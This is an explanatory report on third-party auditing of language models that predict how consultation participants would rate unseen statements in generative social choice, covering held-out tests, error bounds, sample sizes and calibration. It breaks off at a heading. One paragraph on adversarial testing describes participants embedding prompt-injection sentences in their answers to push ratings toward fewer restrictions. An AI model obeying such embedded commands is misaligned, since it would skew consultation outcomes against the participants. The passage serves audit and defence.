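# Third-party auditing of models that predict stakeholder preferences

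## The models and the three ways to check them

Companies that build chatbots, and public bodies such as city councils, sometimes ask many people what a set of rules should contain. A few of these consultations use a language model to predict how participants would judge proposals they haven't seen. Auditing such a model means checking whether its predictions match what people would have answered, and whether they stay reliable when the inputs change or when someone tries to interfere.

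An extrapolating model predicts how people would judge proposals they have not yet seen. The organiser is the body that runs the public input process and uses the predictions. The provider supplies and runs the model, and is sometimes the organiser itself.

### Why an organiser would predict ratings

People will rate only a limited number of statements. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to write and vote on rules for a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic. They used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. The participants wrote 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. People had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, and they cast 34 on average, about an eighth of the 275. In larger conversations, each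 person votes on a much smaller share. One Polis conversation in the data behind *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) has 1,719 comments, so a person who votes on 20 of them covers about 1 percent.

Platforms already use statistics to estimate missing votes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes an algorithm that gives each person and each comment a position based on the votes cast, then uses those positions to fill in the rest. This works only for comments that some people have voted on, so it can't be used for a statement that software has just written. A language model can still guess how a participant would vote on that statement, because it works from the statement's wording and what the participant wrote.

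### How generative social choice works

The clearest case is generative social choice, a method that Fish, Gölz and colleagues presented in *Generative Social Choice* (2023). Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, usually over a fixed list of options. In generative social choice, the options are all the statements anyone could write. With a grant from OpenAI, the team piloted the method with 100 US residents on the question of how far a chatbot should adapt to its user.

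1. Participants answer four questions in their own words and rate six example statements.
2. A discriminative query asks the model to predict one participant's rating of one statement. The prompt contains that person's written answers and example ratings, followed by the new statement. The model assigns a probability to each possible rating and the query returns the average, so a 60 percent chance of a 3 and a 40 percent chance of a 4 gives 3.4.
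3. A generative query asks for a new statement that suits a group of a given size. Formally, for a set of people *S* and a number *r*, it seeks the statement whose *r*-th highest rating within *S* is as high as possible. Nobody can search every possible sentence, so the team has the model write several candidates from different subsets of participants. Discriminative queries then predict how everyone in *S* would rate each candidate, and the best one wins.
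4. The winning statement joins the slate, a short list meant to represent everyone. The *r* people with the highest predicted ratings for it leave the pool, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until the slate is full.

With *n* participants and *k* places on the slate, *r* is *n*/*k*. Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. The process must spread participants evenly over the slate's statements. If at least *n*/*k* people would all rate the same statement θ or higher, it must also match at least one of them to a slate statement which that person rates θ or higher. The proof assumes that both kinds of query return perfect answers.

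Because real answers are imperfect, the team also showed the final five statements to a second sample of 100 people, and 93 said that one of the statements captured their view "mostly" or "perfectly". This is good evidence about the five selected statements but none about the rejected ones, because the original participants never saw any of the generated statements. If the model wrongly predicts that a statement is unpopular, it is dropped and no human rating exposes the mistake.

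Suppose a company asks 2,000 participants about chatbot conduct and wants a slate of 20 statements, so each statement stands for 100 people. If exactly 100 participants share a distinct view, such as that a chatbot should never act as anyone's companion, they are just numerous enough to claim one place on the slate. If the company starts with four candidates and adds six per round, as the pilot did, the model writes 124 candidates and makes about 134,000 predictions. Getting those ratings from the participants instead would require an average of 67 per person, twice as many as participants gave in Collective Constitutional AI. The company would also have to call people back for up to 20 rounds, because each round's candidates depend on who is still in the pool.

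Later designs rely more on the model. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a sequel with the same main title as the earlier paper, presents PROSE, which works from free text alone, with no example ratings. PROSE tries eight candidates for every combination of statement length and approval level, which can add up to hundreds. Asking users to rate the finished slates was infeasible with the paper's datasets, so GPT-4o, the model PROSE uses, scored them through a second prompt. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), model agents that stand in for lawmakers rate the generated statements.

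OpenAI has also used a related step on its own rules, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people ranked chatbot responses and explained their choices. Researchers drafted changes to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' explanations supported each change, refuted it or had no bearing on it. This is coarser than predicting a rating, but it also uses what people wrote to infer what they would think of a rule they had not seen. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not validate the final proposals with the participants.

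### Who does the checking

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) sets out auditors' conventional terms for three kinds of check. In a first-party check, a company examines its own product. In a second-party check, a contractual counterparty, such as a city buying the software, examines the product or hires someone to do so. In a third-party check, an ostensibly independent body is engaged to examine it.

Definitions of "third party" vary. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts the developer's contractors, including the big accounting firms, as second parties, and reserves "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also excludes anyone the audited organisation hires. It counts journalists and non-profits as third-party auditors, but *Outsider Oversight* does not regard their work as auditing in the conventional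 sense.

Here, a third-party auditor means a checker that did not build the model and does not depend on the organiser or provider for its verdict. In the 2,000-person example, the company's data scientists would be first-party checkers, a consultancy on its payroll would be a second-party checker, and a university group with its own funding would be a third-party one. A paid auditor is harder to classify, but it might still qualify as a third party if the company could neither edit its findings nor replace it with a friendlier firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for such safeguards, including standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

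Fish and colleagues' accuracy tests of generative social choice are first-party checks, since the people who designed the prompts also measured how well they worked. They were open about this and released the participants' full responses, but even an honest developer makes choices that shape the result.

One of these is the choice of test items. Fish and colleagues tested predictions on the example statements, which GPT-4 had written in a single call without seeing any participant's answers. The process, however, relies on predictions about statements aimed at particular clusters of people, and accuracy on bland statements may not carry over to pointed ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that a model that agrees with human answers in one setting can still be systematically biased in a related one.

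The developer also picks the metric. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, gives the models' scores under an original and a revised method. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ranked 18th under the original method and fourth under the revised one, even though the revised ranking included 11 newer models. Those models were filling in questionnaires, so their ranks mean little for a slate of rules. But an extrapolating model's rank could also change with the scoring method, since there is no agreed way to score such models.

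The developer also decides which results to publish. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 human experiments in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in humans. A developer could truthfully report the first figure and leave out the second. Bringing in an outside auditor does not solve this problem if the auditor works on the developer's terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns of reporting constraints and conflicts of interest in such arrangements.

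### The three checks

A held-out comparison detects inaccurate predictions. The auditor collects held-out responses, meaning human answers the model did not have when it made its predictions, and measures how far the predictions differ from them. In the running example, the auditor might ask 300 of the 2,000 participants to rate ten candidate statements each, withhold the 3,000 ratings from the provider, and compare them with the model's 3,000 predictions. Suppose the model treats the objection to chatbot companions as ordinary caution, and so predicts that the minority would be content with a mild statement about user wellbeing. The minority's actual ratings would reveal the error, provided the sample included enough of its members (a random 300 would contain about 15).

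A perturbation test catches instability. The auditor changes something that should not matter, or something whose effect on humans is known, and measures how the predictions change. Listing a participant's answers in a different order should not change the predicted rating, while inserting "not" into a statement the participant strongly supports should lower it. Tests of the first kind need no new human answers. Fish and colleagues encountered instability while building the generative query. Their first version used a single prompt, and its output was sensitive to the wording and to the order of the participants' descriptions, which was one reason they switched to several candidates. OpenAI likewise notes that the results of its automated procedure for proposing rule changes can depend on the underlying model.

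An adversarial test, also known as red-teaming, shows whether people can manipulate the model's predictions. Testers look for the most damaging change to the input, whereas a perturbation test makes a neutral one. Manipulation is possible because participants' own words go into the prompt. For example, 40 of the 2,000 participants could end their answers with a sentence instructing the model to give top ratings to any statement that favours fewer restrictions. This is called prompt injection, where text that the model should treat as data works as a command. The auditor would add such sentences to test copies of the answers, then count how many predictions shift and check whether the slate changes. Fish and colleagues write that their process has yet to be hardened against malicious participant input, and Boehmer and colleagues list the same risk for PROSE.

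A model can pass one of these checks and fail another. In the extreme case, a model that returns a 3 for every person and every statement is unaffected by rewording or injected commands, but it is useless, and a held-out comparison shows this immediately. The opposite failure is easier to miss, because a model may predict honest participants well and still be steered by the commands that the forty participants inserted. A held-out comparison built from honest answers would not detect this.

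Boehmer and colleagues report a real case close to this. They took 51 people from a Polis conversation about improvements to Bowling Green, Kentucky, and picked five statements each person had voted for and five they had voted against. GPT-4o then scored the statements under two different prompts, using the person's own written comments. With either prompt, 84 percent of the people had a higher average score for the statements they had supported. The prompts therefore tie on a held-out comparison, but they gave opposite results for eight of the 51 people, and each was right about four of them. The person-by-person correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.13.

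Boehmer and colleagues welcomed the low correlation because they wanted a judge for their slates that was independent of the system that had produced them. An auditor has reason to see it as a problem, because for about one person in six, whether the model gets their preferences right depends on which prompt the provider chose. Comparing the two prompts is a harsher test than reordering a list, since they have the model judge somewhat different things. With one, the model scores agreement and then deducts points for missing detail. With the other, it reasons step by step about how fully a statement sums up the person's opinion.

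## How prediction errors change the outcome, and how many people a check needs

A wrong prediction matters only if it changes which statements are chosen for the slate. Fish and colleagues proved a guarantee that assumes perfect answers, and Boehmer and colleagues worked out how much of it still holds when the errors are limited in size. Their theorem depends on the model's largest error, but developers' validations mostly report the average error.

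### What survives when the queries are wrong

Boehmer and colleagues let each participant rate statements from 1 up to some maximum. A discriminative query is β-accurate if its prediction is within β of the rating the participant would really give, for every participant and every statement anyone could write. If β is 1 and a participant's true rating is 4, the prediction can lie anywhere from 3 to 5.

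The generative query works a little differently here than in the original pilot. It takes a group of people, a rating level ℓ and a maximum length of *x* words, and seeks the statement within that length that the most people in the group would rate ℓ or higher. Three numbers describe how far it may fall short:

- γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible supporters that the returned statement must win. If the best statement would have 100 supporters and γ is 0.8, the query must return one with at least 80.
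- δ is the number of rating points by which those supporters may fall below ℓ. With ℓ at 5 and δ at 1, a person who would rate the statement 4 still counts.
- μ, also between 0 and 1, shortens the length limit. The query only has to compete with the best statement of about μ*x* words. Boehmer and colleagues added this because GPT-4o often wrote less than they allowed.

Perfect queries have β and δ at 0, and γ and μ at 1.

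The slate has a budget of *B* words, and each of the *n* participants has a claim to an equal share. In the running example, 2,000 participants might share 500 words. A 25-word statement then uses the combined claims of 100 people, the same number as before.

The approximate guarantee is called (*b*,*d*)-costBJR, a looser form of balanced justified representation that takes length into account. The process matches every participant to one statement on the slate, and longer statements get proportionally more people. A slate breaks the condition if some group can point to a statement α and a rating θ for which all of the following hold:

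1. The group has at least *d* times as many people as α's length requires.
2. Every member would rate α at θ or higher.
3. Every member rates their own matched statement below θ − *b*.

The parameter *b* is the number of rating points a group can lose before it has grounds for complaint, and *d* is how many times its fair size the group must be before it can complain. Setting *b* to 0 and *d* to 1 gives the exact condition.

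Boehmer and colleagues prove that their most thorough algorithm achieves *b* = 2β + δ and *d* = 1/(γμ). Suppose β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9. Then *b* is 3 and *d* is about 1.39, so the guarantee covers only groups of 139 or more and does not protect the 100 people who object to chatbot companions. If all 139 people in a group would rate some statement 6, at least one of them is guaranteed to get a statement they rate 3 or higher.

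β counts twice because the process can lose points at two moments. It starts by looking for statements that people rate at the top of the scale, then lowers the bar step by step. If predictions run β too low, the algorithm recognises a group's favourite only after the bar has dropped by β. At that lower bar, predictions that run β too high can let in a statement the group likes β less than the bar requires. On a scale of 1 to 6 nobody can lose more than 5 points, so the guarantee is empty once 2β + δ reaches 5. With a perfect generative query, that happens when β is 2.5, half the width of the scale.

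A better algorithm would not help much. Boehmer and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee a *b* below 2β + δ. For δ = 0, their proof uses a group that truly rates some statements 1 and others 2β + 1, while the model predicts 1 + β for all of them. Every prediction is within β of the truth, but an algorithm can't distinguish the statements because their predicted ratings are identical. A second lower bound concerns group size. For a slate of |*W*| statements, no algorithm can guarantee a *d* as low as |*W*|/(μ(|*W*|γ + 1)), however large *b* is. With 20 statements and the values above, this bound is 1.31, and the algorithm achieves 1.39. The difference shrinks as slates get longer.

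The theorem also applies only to an algorithm that tries every whole-number length up to the full budget, which practical systems may not do. A faster version loses its guarantee when β is above 0. PROSE, the working system in the same paper, had a budget of 160 words on three of its four datasets and tried 17 lengths on those. An auditor therefore couldn't cite the theorem for PROSE as Boehmer and colleagues ran it, even if someone knew β.

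The theorem describes the worst case, and the process did much better in simulations. Boehmer and colleagues created 60 artificial participants at a time, whose true ratings they could compute, and ran the thorough algorithm on 100 such groups. With perfect queries, no slate broke the exact condition. With β and δ at 1 and γ and μ at 0.85, 45 slates broke it. With β and δ at 2 and γ and μ at 0.7, all 100 did. Ratings could range from −7.5 to 12.5, so an error of one or two points was small. The first step up in error lowered the average rating by 0.23 points and the rating at the tenth percentile by 0.53, so the people the slate already served worst lost more than twice as much as the average person.

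Similarly, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) found that a model that writes a single common-ground statement produced significantly worse statements when it was poorly tuned to the population. ChatGPT generated the preferences in that experiment, so it shows that the mechanism exists but not how large the effect is among people.

### Average error and worst-case error

In a later pilot on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 0.93 on a seven-point scale. This average could come from predictions that are all about a point off, or from a model that is exactly right 84.5 percent of the time and wrong by the full 6 points otherwise. In the second case, β would be 6 and the guarantee would be empty. The actual errors are probably much closer to the first case, because the model rarely reversed the order of two ratings that were more than one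 step apart. But the test covered 100 people and five statements, and β has to hold for every statement the process might produce.

A low average error can hide large errors about a small group. In the running example, suppose the 2,000 participants rate statements from 0 to 100, and the model is right about 1,900 of them but wrong by 40 points about the 100 who object to chatbot companions. The average error is 100 × 40 / 2,000, or 2 points. Suppose also that the process has two candidate statements, a ban on chatbots acting as companions and a mild statement about user wellbeing.

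| | Ban on companions | Wellbeing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Objectors, true rating | 90 | 30 |
| Objectors, predicted rating | 50 | 70 |
| Everyone else, true and predicted | 10 | 60 |

In each round, the process scores a candidate by its 100th-highest predicted rating. With the true ratings, the ban would score 90 and the wellbeing statement 60, so the ban would take a place on the slate. With the predicted ratings, the ban scores 50 and the wellbeing statement 70. The process therefore chooses the wellbeing statement, matches the 100 objectors to it and removes them from the pool. They are predicted to like this statement, but they would actually rate it 30. Their removal leaves the ban without the supporters it needs to win a place in a later round.

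This outcome still satisfies the approximate guarantee. When β is 40, *b* is 80, so the theorem ensures only that at least one objector gets a statement they rate 10 or higher.

Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, study chatbots that consult a few simulated people before answering a contentious question. Their guarantee depends on the largest gap between any person's view and the answer of that person's simulation. They also had no human ratings to measure this gap, so their experiments treat the simulated answers as the people's real views. Even under this assumption, representation got worse as the number of places for simulated people rose from 3 to 10. They suggest that more places mean smaller groups, and that prediction errors harm small groups more.

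Scoring one question at a time can also hide errors. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compared simulated survey respondents with real ones, using each respondent's full set of answers. Under the main settings, every language model did worse than a crude baseline that draws the answer to each question independently, and the usual question-by-question scores didn't reveal this. The size of the problem may be different for an extrapolating model, which works from a real participant's words instead of inventing a respondent. But a minority often consists of people who hold an unusual combination of views, and checking one statement at a time wouldn't show whether the model handles such combinations.

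No finite test can establish β, because β covers statements that nobody has written yet. An auditor can instead estimate how often predictions miss by more than some chosen amount. If 300 randomly chosen predictions, each about a different person, contain no miss above 20 points, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of such predictions miss by more than that. In the running example, about 15 of the 300 would be off by 40 points, and the auditor would notice them. With real ratings, some large misses will come from the respondent and not the model, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Averaging over a large enough group cancels much of this noise.

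### How many people to ask

For a yes-or-no question, pollsters calculate the 95 percent margin of error as 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share who say yes and *n* is the number of people in a random sample. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, and a margin of ±3 points then takes about 1,070 people. The same sample size is enough for an average rating from 0 to 100, because the standard deviation of the ratings is at most 50, the same as for evenly split answers scored as 0 or 100. If the standard deviation is 25, every margin below is half as wide.

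A random sample of 1,070 participants includes only about 53 members of a 5 percent minority, so the margin of error for that group is about ±13 points. In the running example, an auditor who checked only the overall result would miss the problem, because the 2-point error is within the ±3-point margin. The auditor could find it only by checking the 53 objectors separately, since their 40-point error is three times the margin for their group. A 10-point error could go unnoticed among 53 people and still decide a close contest between two candidates.

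| Margin wanted within a 5 percent minority | Minority members needed | Random sample needed to find them |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 1,900 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 7,700 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | 21,300 |

These figures assume a large population, such as all of a chatbot's users. If the auditor only wants to describe the 2,000 participants, a margin of ±3 requires about 700 people, because the sample then includes a large share of them. About 35 of those 700 belong to the minority, and the margin for that group is again about ±13.

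The same margins apply to a single statement if everyone in the sample rates it. But if each of 1,070 people rated only ten of the running example's 124 candidate statements, each statement would get about 86 ratings, about four of them from the minority. An auditor can pool ratings across statements to estimate the model's average error for the minority, but four ratings are too few to show whether its prediction for a particular statement was wrong.

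Checking more groups for bias makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor checks 20 groups at the 95 percent level and the model is unbiased in all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 percent, assuming the groups are independent. The simplest correction is to require stronger evidence for each group, which widens the margin for 53 people from ±13 to about ±21. An auditor who names the groups of interest before seeing the results has fewer groups to correct for.

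Oversampling avoids the need for a sample of 21,300. The auditor makes the minority a larger share of the sample than of the population, then reduces its members' weight when calculating the overall result. If 400 of the 1,070 people come from the minority, the minority's margin falls from ±13 to about ±5, while the overall margin rises only from ±3 to ±3.6. Without the weights, the minority would count as 37 percent of the population, and the example's average error would appear to be 15 points instead of 2.

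To oversample a group, the auditor must be able to find its members. This is easy for groups defined by age or region, but finding people who hold a particular opinion requires a screening question or the participants' earlier answers. Using the extrapolating model to identify the minority would be a mistake, because it would tend to miss the people whose views it predicts wrongly.

There is no standard number of people that makes a check sufficient. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on simulated consumer panels, rejects a universal minimum. The number depends on the response rate, how much answers vary, the subgroup and the quantity the auditor wants to know, among other things.

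Checking whether a slate represents a wider population is harder still, even with perfect predictions. In *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, Kehne (2026) studies how many randomly drawn voters are needed to find a representative committee of *k* candidates. Ignoring logarithmic terms, a sample that grows with *k*⁴ is always enough, and some elections require one that grows with *k*³. At those rates, doubling a slate from 10 to 20 statements multiplies the required sample by 8 to 16. The difficulty comes from groups close to the threshold, since a modest sample can't tell a group of 4.9 percent from one of 5 percent. Kehne also finds that fewer voters are enough under slightly looser conditions, and in the real participatory budgeting votes in the study.

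Kraiczy and colleagues use a looser standard that allows some slack in both group size and rating level. With 20 places and a slack of 3 percentage points, only groups of 8 percent or more have a claim to a place. For a city of a million people, their formula gives a sample size of about 11,400, with a 5 percent risk of failure. A panel of 2,000 can produce a slate that suits its own members, but the slate would not be guaranteed to suit a 5 percent minority in the city.

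### Correcting predictions with human answers

An auditor who has collected human answers can use them to repair an estimate as well as to judge the model. Statistical calibration uses a sample of human answers to estimate the bias in a larger set of predictions and remove it. The version known as prediction-powered inference has a simple formula for an average:

calibrated average = average prediction for everyone + average of (human answer − prediction) in the sample

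Suppose the model's predictions for all 2,000 participants average 62 for some statement. The auditor asks 200 randomly chosen participants for their real ratings, which average 55. The model had predicted an average of 61 for these 200, so it was 6 points too high. The calibrated average is 62 − 6, or 56. This is one point above the plain human average because the model predicted slightly lower ratings for the 200 than for the participants as a whole.

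Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, explain why a biased model does not bias the calibrated estimate. If the predictions are 6 points too high on average, the first term is 6 points too high and the second is 6 points too low, so the bias cancels. The predictions help only if they track the differences between people. When they explain a share *R*² of the variation in human answers, the calibrated estimate from *n* respondents is about as precise as a survey of *n*/(1 − *R*²) people without predictions. With 200 respondents, an *R*² of 0.10 gives the precision of 222 people, and an *R*² of 0.40 gives the precision of 333.

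Adding model predictions to human answers has so far improved precision only slightly. Wei and Zhu tested 83 outcomes from two large US surveys, using models that predicted people's answers from census-type information. Conventional statistical models raised the effective sample size by about 7 to 12 percent when estimating averages, and language models raised it by less. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which they also cite, found a gain of up to 14 percent. An extrapolating model uses what each participant has written about the topic, so it might do better than a model that uses only demographics, but an auditor would have to measure that.

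With poor predictions, the basic formula can give a less precise estimate than the human answers alone. A refinement multiplies the adjustment by a number λ, which the analyst chooses to make the estimate as precise as possible. In the example, the estimate is 55 + λ, so λ = 1 gives the calibrated 56 and λ = 0 gives the human average of 55.

Calibration assumes that the human sample comes from the same population as the predictions, drawn either at random or with known chances of selection that the analyst can correct for. It also assumes that the model did not train on those answers, because otherwise the measured error will be smaller than the error elsewhere. Non-response can break the first assumption. If people who dislike chatbots ignore a survey from a chatbot company, the correction describes only those who replied. Hullman and colleagues point to "doubly robust" methods, which combine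 a model of who responds with a model of the answers. The resulting estimate is valid if either model is correct, but remains biased if both are wrong.

Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers who have enough human answers to estimate the bias reliably would be just as satisfied using those answers alone. For a single average, they often would be. Calibration is easier to justify when each answer is expensive and the organiser needs as much precision as possible.

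Generative social choice poses a further problem because it uses individual predictions, while the basic formula corrects an average. In the running example, the model underestimates the ban's average rating by 2 points. If the organiser added 2 points to everyone's predicted rating of the ban, the objectors' ratings would rise from 50 to 52, and the wellbeing statement would still win with 70. The organiser would have to estimate the correction from the objectors alone, which again requires enough of them in the sample.

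Hullman and colleagues describe a variant better suited to the process, which trains a separate model to predict the error from a person's characteristics and then subtracts the predicted error from each prediction. This could raise the objectors' scores without changing anyone else's. But it would work only if the auditor's data showed which characteristics go with the error, and a sample with few objectors might not show this.

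### Does a good result carry over?

Calibration needs human answers for the quantity in question. Many developers instead show that a model agrees with people in one setting, then use its output in a related setting where they have no human answers. Hullman and colleagues call this "validate-then-simulate" and argue that it can't support firm conclusions.

Hullman and colleagues take two conditions from the econometrics literature. The model's training data must not include the test material, or its score will overstate how well it performs on new material. The model's errors must also not change the averages the analysis depends on, and a low error rate doesn't ensure this. Suppose a researcher compares donations by supporters of two parties of equal size. If the model's predictions are $3 too high for one party and $3 too low for the other, its average error is zero, but its estimate of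 the difference between the parties is off by $6. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90 percent accurate produced an estimate that was biased by roughly 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

A slate depends on comparisons of this kind, between groups and between candidate statements. Choosing the statements with the highest predicted scores adds to the problem, because it favors statements that the model happens to overrate. The model will therefore tend to overrate the winners more than the statements in a validation set. This could happen even if the model had no overall bias.

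Hullman and colleagues allow one way of generalising from a test, which is to list every case of interest and choose at random which ones to check with people. The measured accuracy then applies to the whole list within a margin of error, even if the model memorised some of the material. An auditor could do this after a run of generative social choice, when the candidates exist and the log contains about 134,000 predictions. The auditor would draw predictions at random from the log and ask those participants for their real ratings, which would measure accuracy on the predictions used to build the slate. The result would hold only for that run and topic, so a new consultation would need a new draw.

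Defenders of simulation reasonably reply that much research doesn't need firm conclusions from the model, because researchers can use it to decide what to ask people and then rely on the people's answers. The strongest evidence for this approach comes from Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* They simulated 1,271 people who had answered a 2025 survey in the Baltimore area by giving GPT-4.1 each person's profile and answers to 258 questions. Before the 2026 survey began, they publicly registered predictions for 22 new questions. Nobody had answered those questions yet, so the model can't have memorised the results.

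The predictions ranked the 22 questions by average answer fairly well. Their rank correlation with the real survey was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for two simple statistical methods. The model also predicted which questions would divide city from county residents, with a correlation of 0.88. It didn't reliably predict which questions would produce the most varied answers, and the correlation was only 0.08 for differences between conservatives and liberals.

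The political result is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. Conservatives and liberals differed little on these mostly local questions, and when Bafna and colleagues split the human sample into random halves, the two halves' rankings correlated at only 0.35. Because the political differences were so small, the study also provides little evidence about how a model would do on an issue that divides people sharply.

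*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts simulated respondents for guessing the direction of an effect in a pilot study, but not as replacements for a human sample. Hullman and colleagues agree that exploratory use carries less risk, but warn that it can still waste effort. Language models tend to exaggerate effects. In one set of experiments that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects and failed on two of the smaller ones.

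The defence works when people can correct the model's mistakes. A researcher who drops a good survey question can usually add it the following year. But participants in generative social choice can't restore a rejected statement, and the objectors in the running example would never learn that a ban on companions had been a candidate.

An organiser could move closer to exploratory use by having the model cut the 124 candidates to 30 and asking people to rate those. The organiser should also ask them to rate a random sample of the other 94, with extra raters from small groups. A sample of ten would have roughly a one in nine chance of including the ban, so an organiser worried about a particular minority would do better to add the statements closest to that minority's own words.

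## Comparisons with human answers the model has not seen

The score from a held-out comparison means little by itself. A model that matches 70 percent of people's answers might be close to the best anyone could do, or it might do worse than a simple formula that uses nothing people wrote. The score also depends on how hard the test is, which varies with the answers the auditor withheld from the model.

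### Which answers to withhold

An auditor can withhold individual ratings, whole statements, whole people, or everything after a certain date. Withholding individual ratings is the easiest. In the running example, the auditor would hide a few ratings of each example statement and ask the provider to predict them. But the provider would still have the other ratings of the same statement, which it won't have for a newly written one, so withholding every rating of a statement is closer to the real task.

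The auditor needs participants whose answers the developer did not use while writing the prompt. If a developer rewrites a prompt until it predicts 100 participants well, it will probably predict those 100 better than the next 100, even though the model never saw the ratings it was predicting.

Dates matter because a language model may have read the answers, or news reports that summarise them, during training. In its November 2026 report *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, makes this complaint about most tests of simulated respondents. The report describes an early success in which a model's simulated votes matched those of real respondents to American election surveys 90 percent of the time. The model could have done this without memorising any individual's answers, by learning from news coverage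 how each kind of voter usually votes.

Memorised individual answers would help a model predict how one participant will rate a new statement, though a memorised poll result is little help. Newer models may have trained on the full responses that Fish and colleagues released from their abortion pilot. An auditor who tests a current model on that data can't tell whether its answers are predicted or memorised.

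*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns of Verasight, reports that a simulation system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people preferred for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions it was off by as much as 12.8 points. This pattern looks like memorisation, but it could also arise because the most familiar political questions divide people by party, so a profile that includes someone's party largely predicts their answer. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need new questions that divide people by party and old ones that don't.

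The comparison is safest when the provider finalizes the model and the prompt before anyone collects the human answers. Bafna and colleagues did this with their Baltimore survey, and Verasight did it with its Senate forecasts.

### What counts as a good score

People often answer the same question differently when asked twice. The test–retest ceiling is how well people's own repeated answers agree, and it serves as a realistic upper limit for a predictor. Researchers often divide by it:

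normalised accuracy = share of answers the model matches ÷ share of answers people repeat

If the model matches 68 percent of people's answers and people repeat 80 percent of their own, the normalised accuracy is 85 percent.

A model can score above the ceiling. Suppose a person answers a question at random, saying yes 80 percent of the time and no 20 percent of the time. Two of that person's answers will agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts yes will be right 80 percent of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 118 percent (80/68). Something similar happens with ratings on a scale. Two ratings from one person both contain random variation, but a perfect prediction of the person's settled opinion contains none, so it would typically miss a rating by about 30 percent less than the two ratings differ from each other.

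The ceiling also depends on the wait between the two rounds, because people remember their answers if it is too short and some change their minds if it is too long. In the running example, the auditor might ask 100 of the 300 raters to rate the same ten statements again after two weeks. Measuring the ceiling separately for any group of interest would be worthwhile. If the people who object to chatbot companions hold firmer opinions than everyone else, an overall ceiling would be too low for them, and the auditor would attribute too much of the model's error to inconsistency in their answers.

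A model's agreement with itself cannot replace either number. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, using human samples and 21 sets of answers from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research centre's blog, explains that the simulated surveys could reproduce themselves well over time without becoming equally good at reproducing people. If a provider reports that its model gives the same prediction on every run, it has therefore shown that the model's errors are repeatable but not that its predictions match people's answers.

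A score near the ceiling can be unimpressive if a much simpler method also reaches it. In an August 2026 psychometric audit, the best language model scored 0.81 and a statistical baseline scored 0.82, compared with 0.89 for the same people's real answers. The model therefore reached 91 percent of the human figure, and the baseline reached 92 percent.

The right baseline depends on the task. A baseline for a new statement can't use other people's ratings of that statement, but it can use the participant's example ratings, age and region. Another good baseline is the same language model without the participant's answers. If it does nearly as well as the full model, those answers add little and the full model is mostly predicting what a typical person would say.

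The auditor must also decide whether to score predictions for individuals, for subgroups or for the whole population. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, scored these levels separately in a test with 1,500 respondents. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, simulated samples came within four points of the population figures on frequently asked political questions. Their subgroup error, the gap between predicted and actual answers within one part of the population, averaged 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest groups. The population figures were closer because subgroup errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

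A slate needs accuracy about individuals, because the process ranks candidate statements by their 100th-highest predicted rating. The ban on companions from the running example shows what can go wrong. Suppose two models predict its ratings:

| | 100 objectors | 1,900 others | Average | 100th-highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ratings | 90 | 10 | 14 | 90 |
| Model A | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
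| Model B | 85 | 20 | 23 | 85 |

Model A gets the population average exactly right but is useless here, because it doesn't identify the objectors. Model B misses the average by 9 points but would still rank the ban above the wellbeing statement, which scores 60. Any model that reports an expected rating has some of Model A's problem. When a person's rating is uncertain, the prediction falls near the middle of the scale, so predictions vary less than real ratings, and statements with a few strong supporters look weaker than they are.

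An auditor can check this directly using real ratings from a random 300 of the 2,000 participants. The 15th-highest rating in that sample corresponds roughly to the 100th-highest overall. The auditor would compare the predicted and actual figures for each candidate and see whether the same candidate ranks first on both.

### What the developers found

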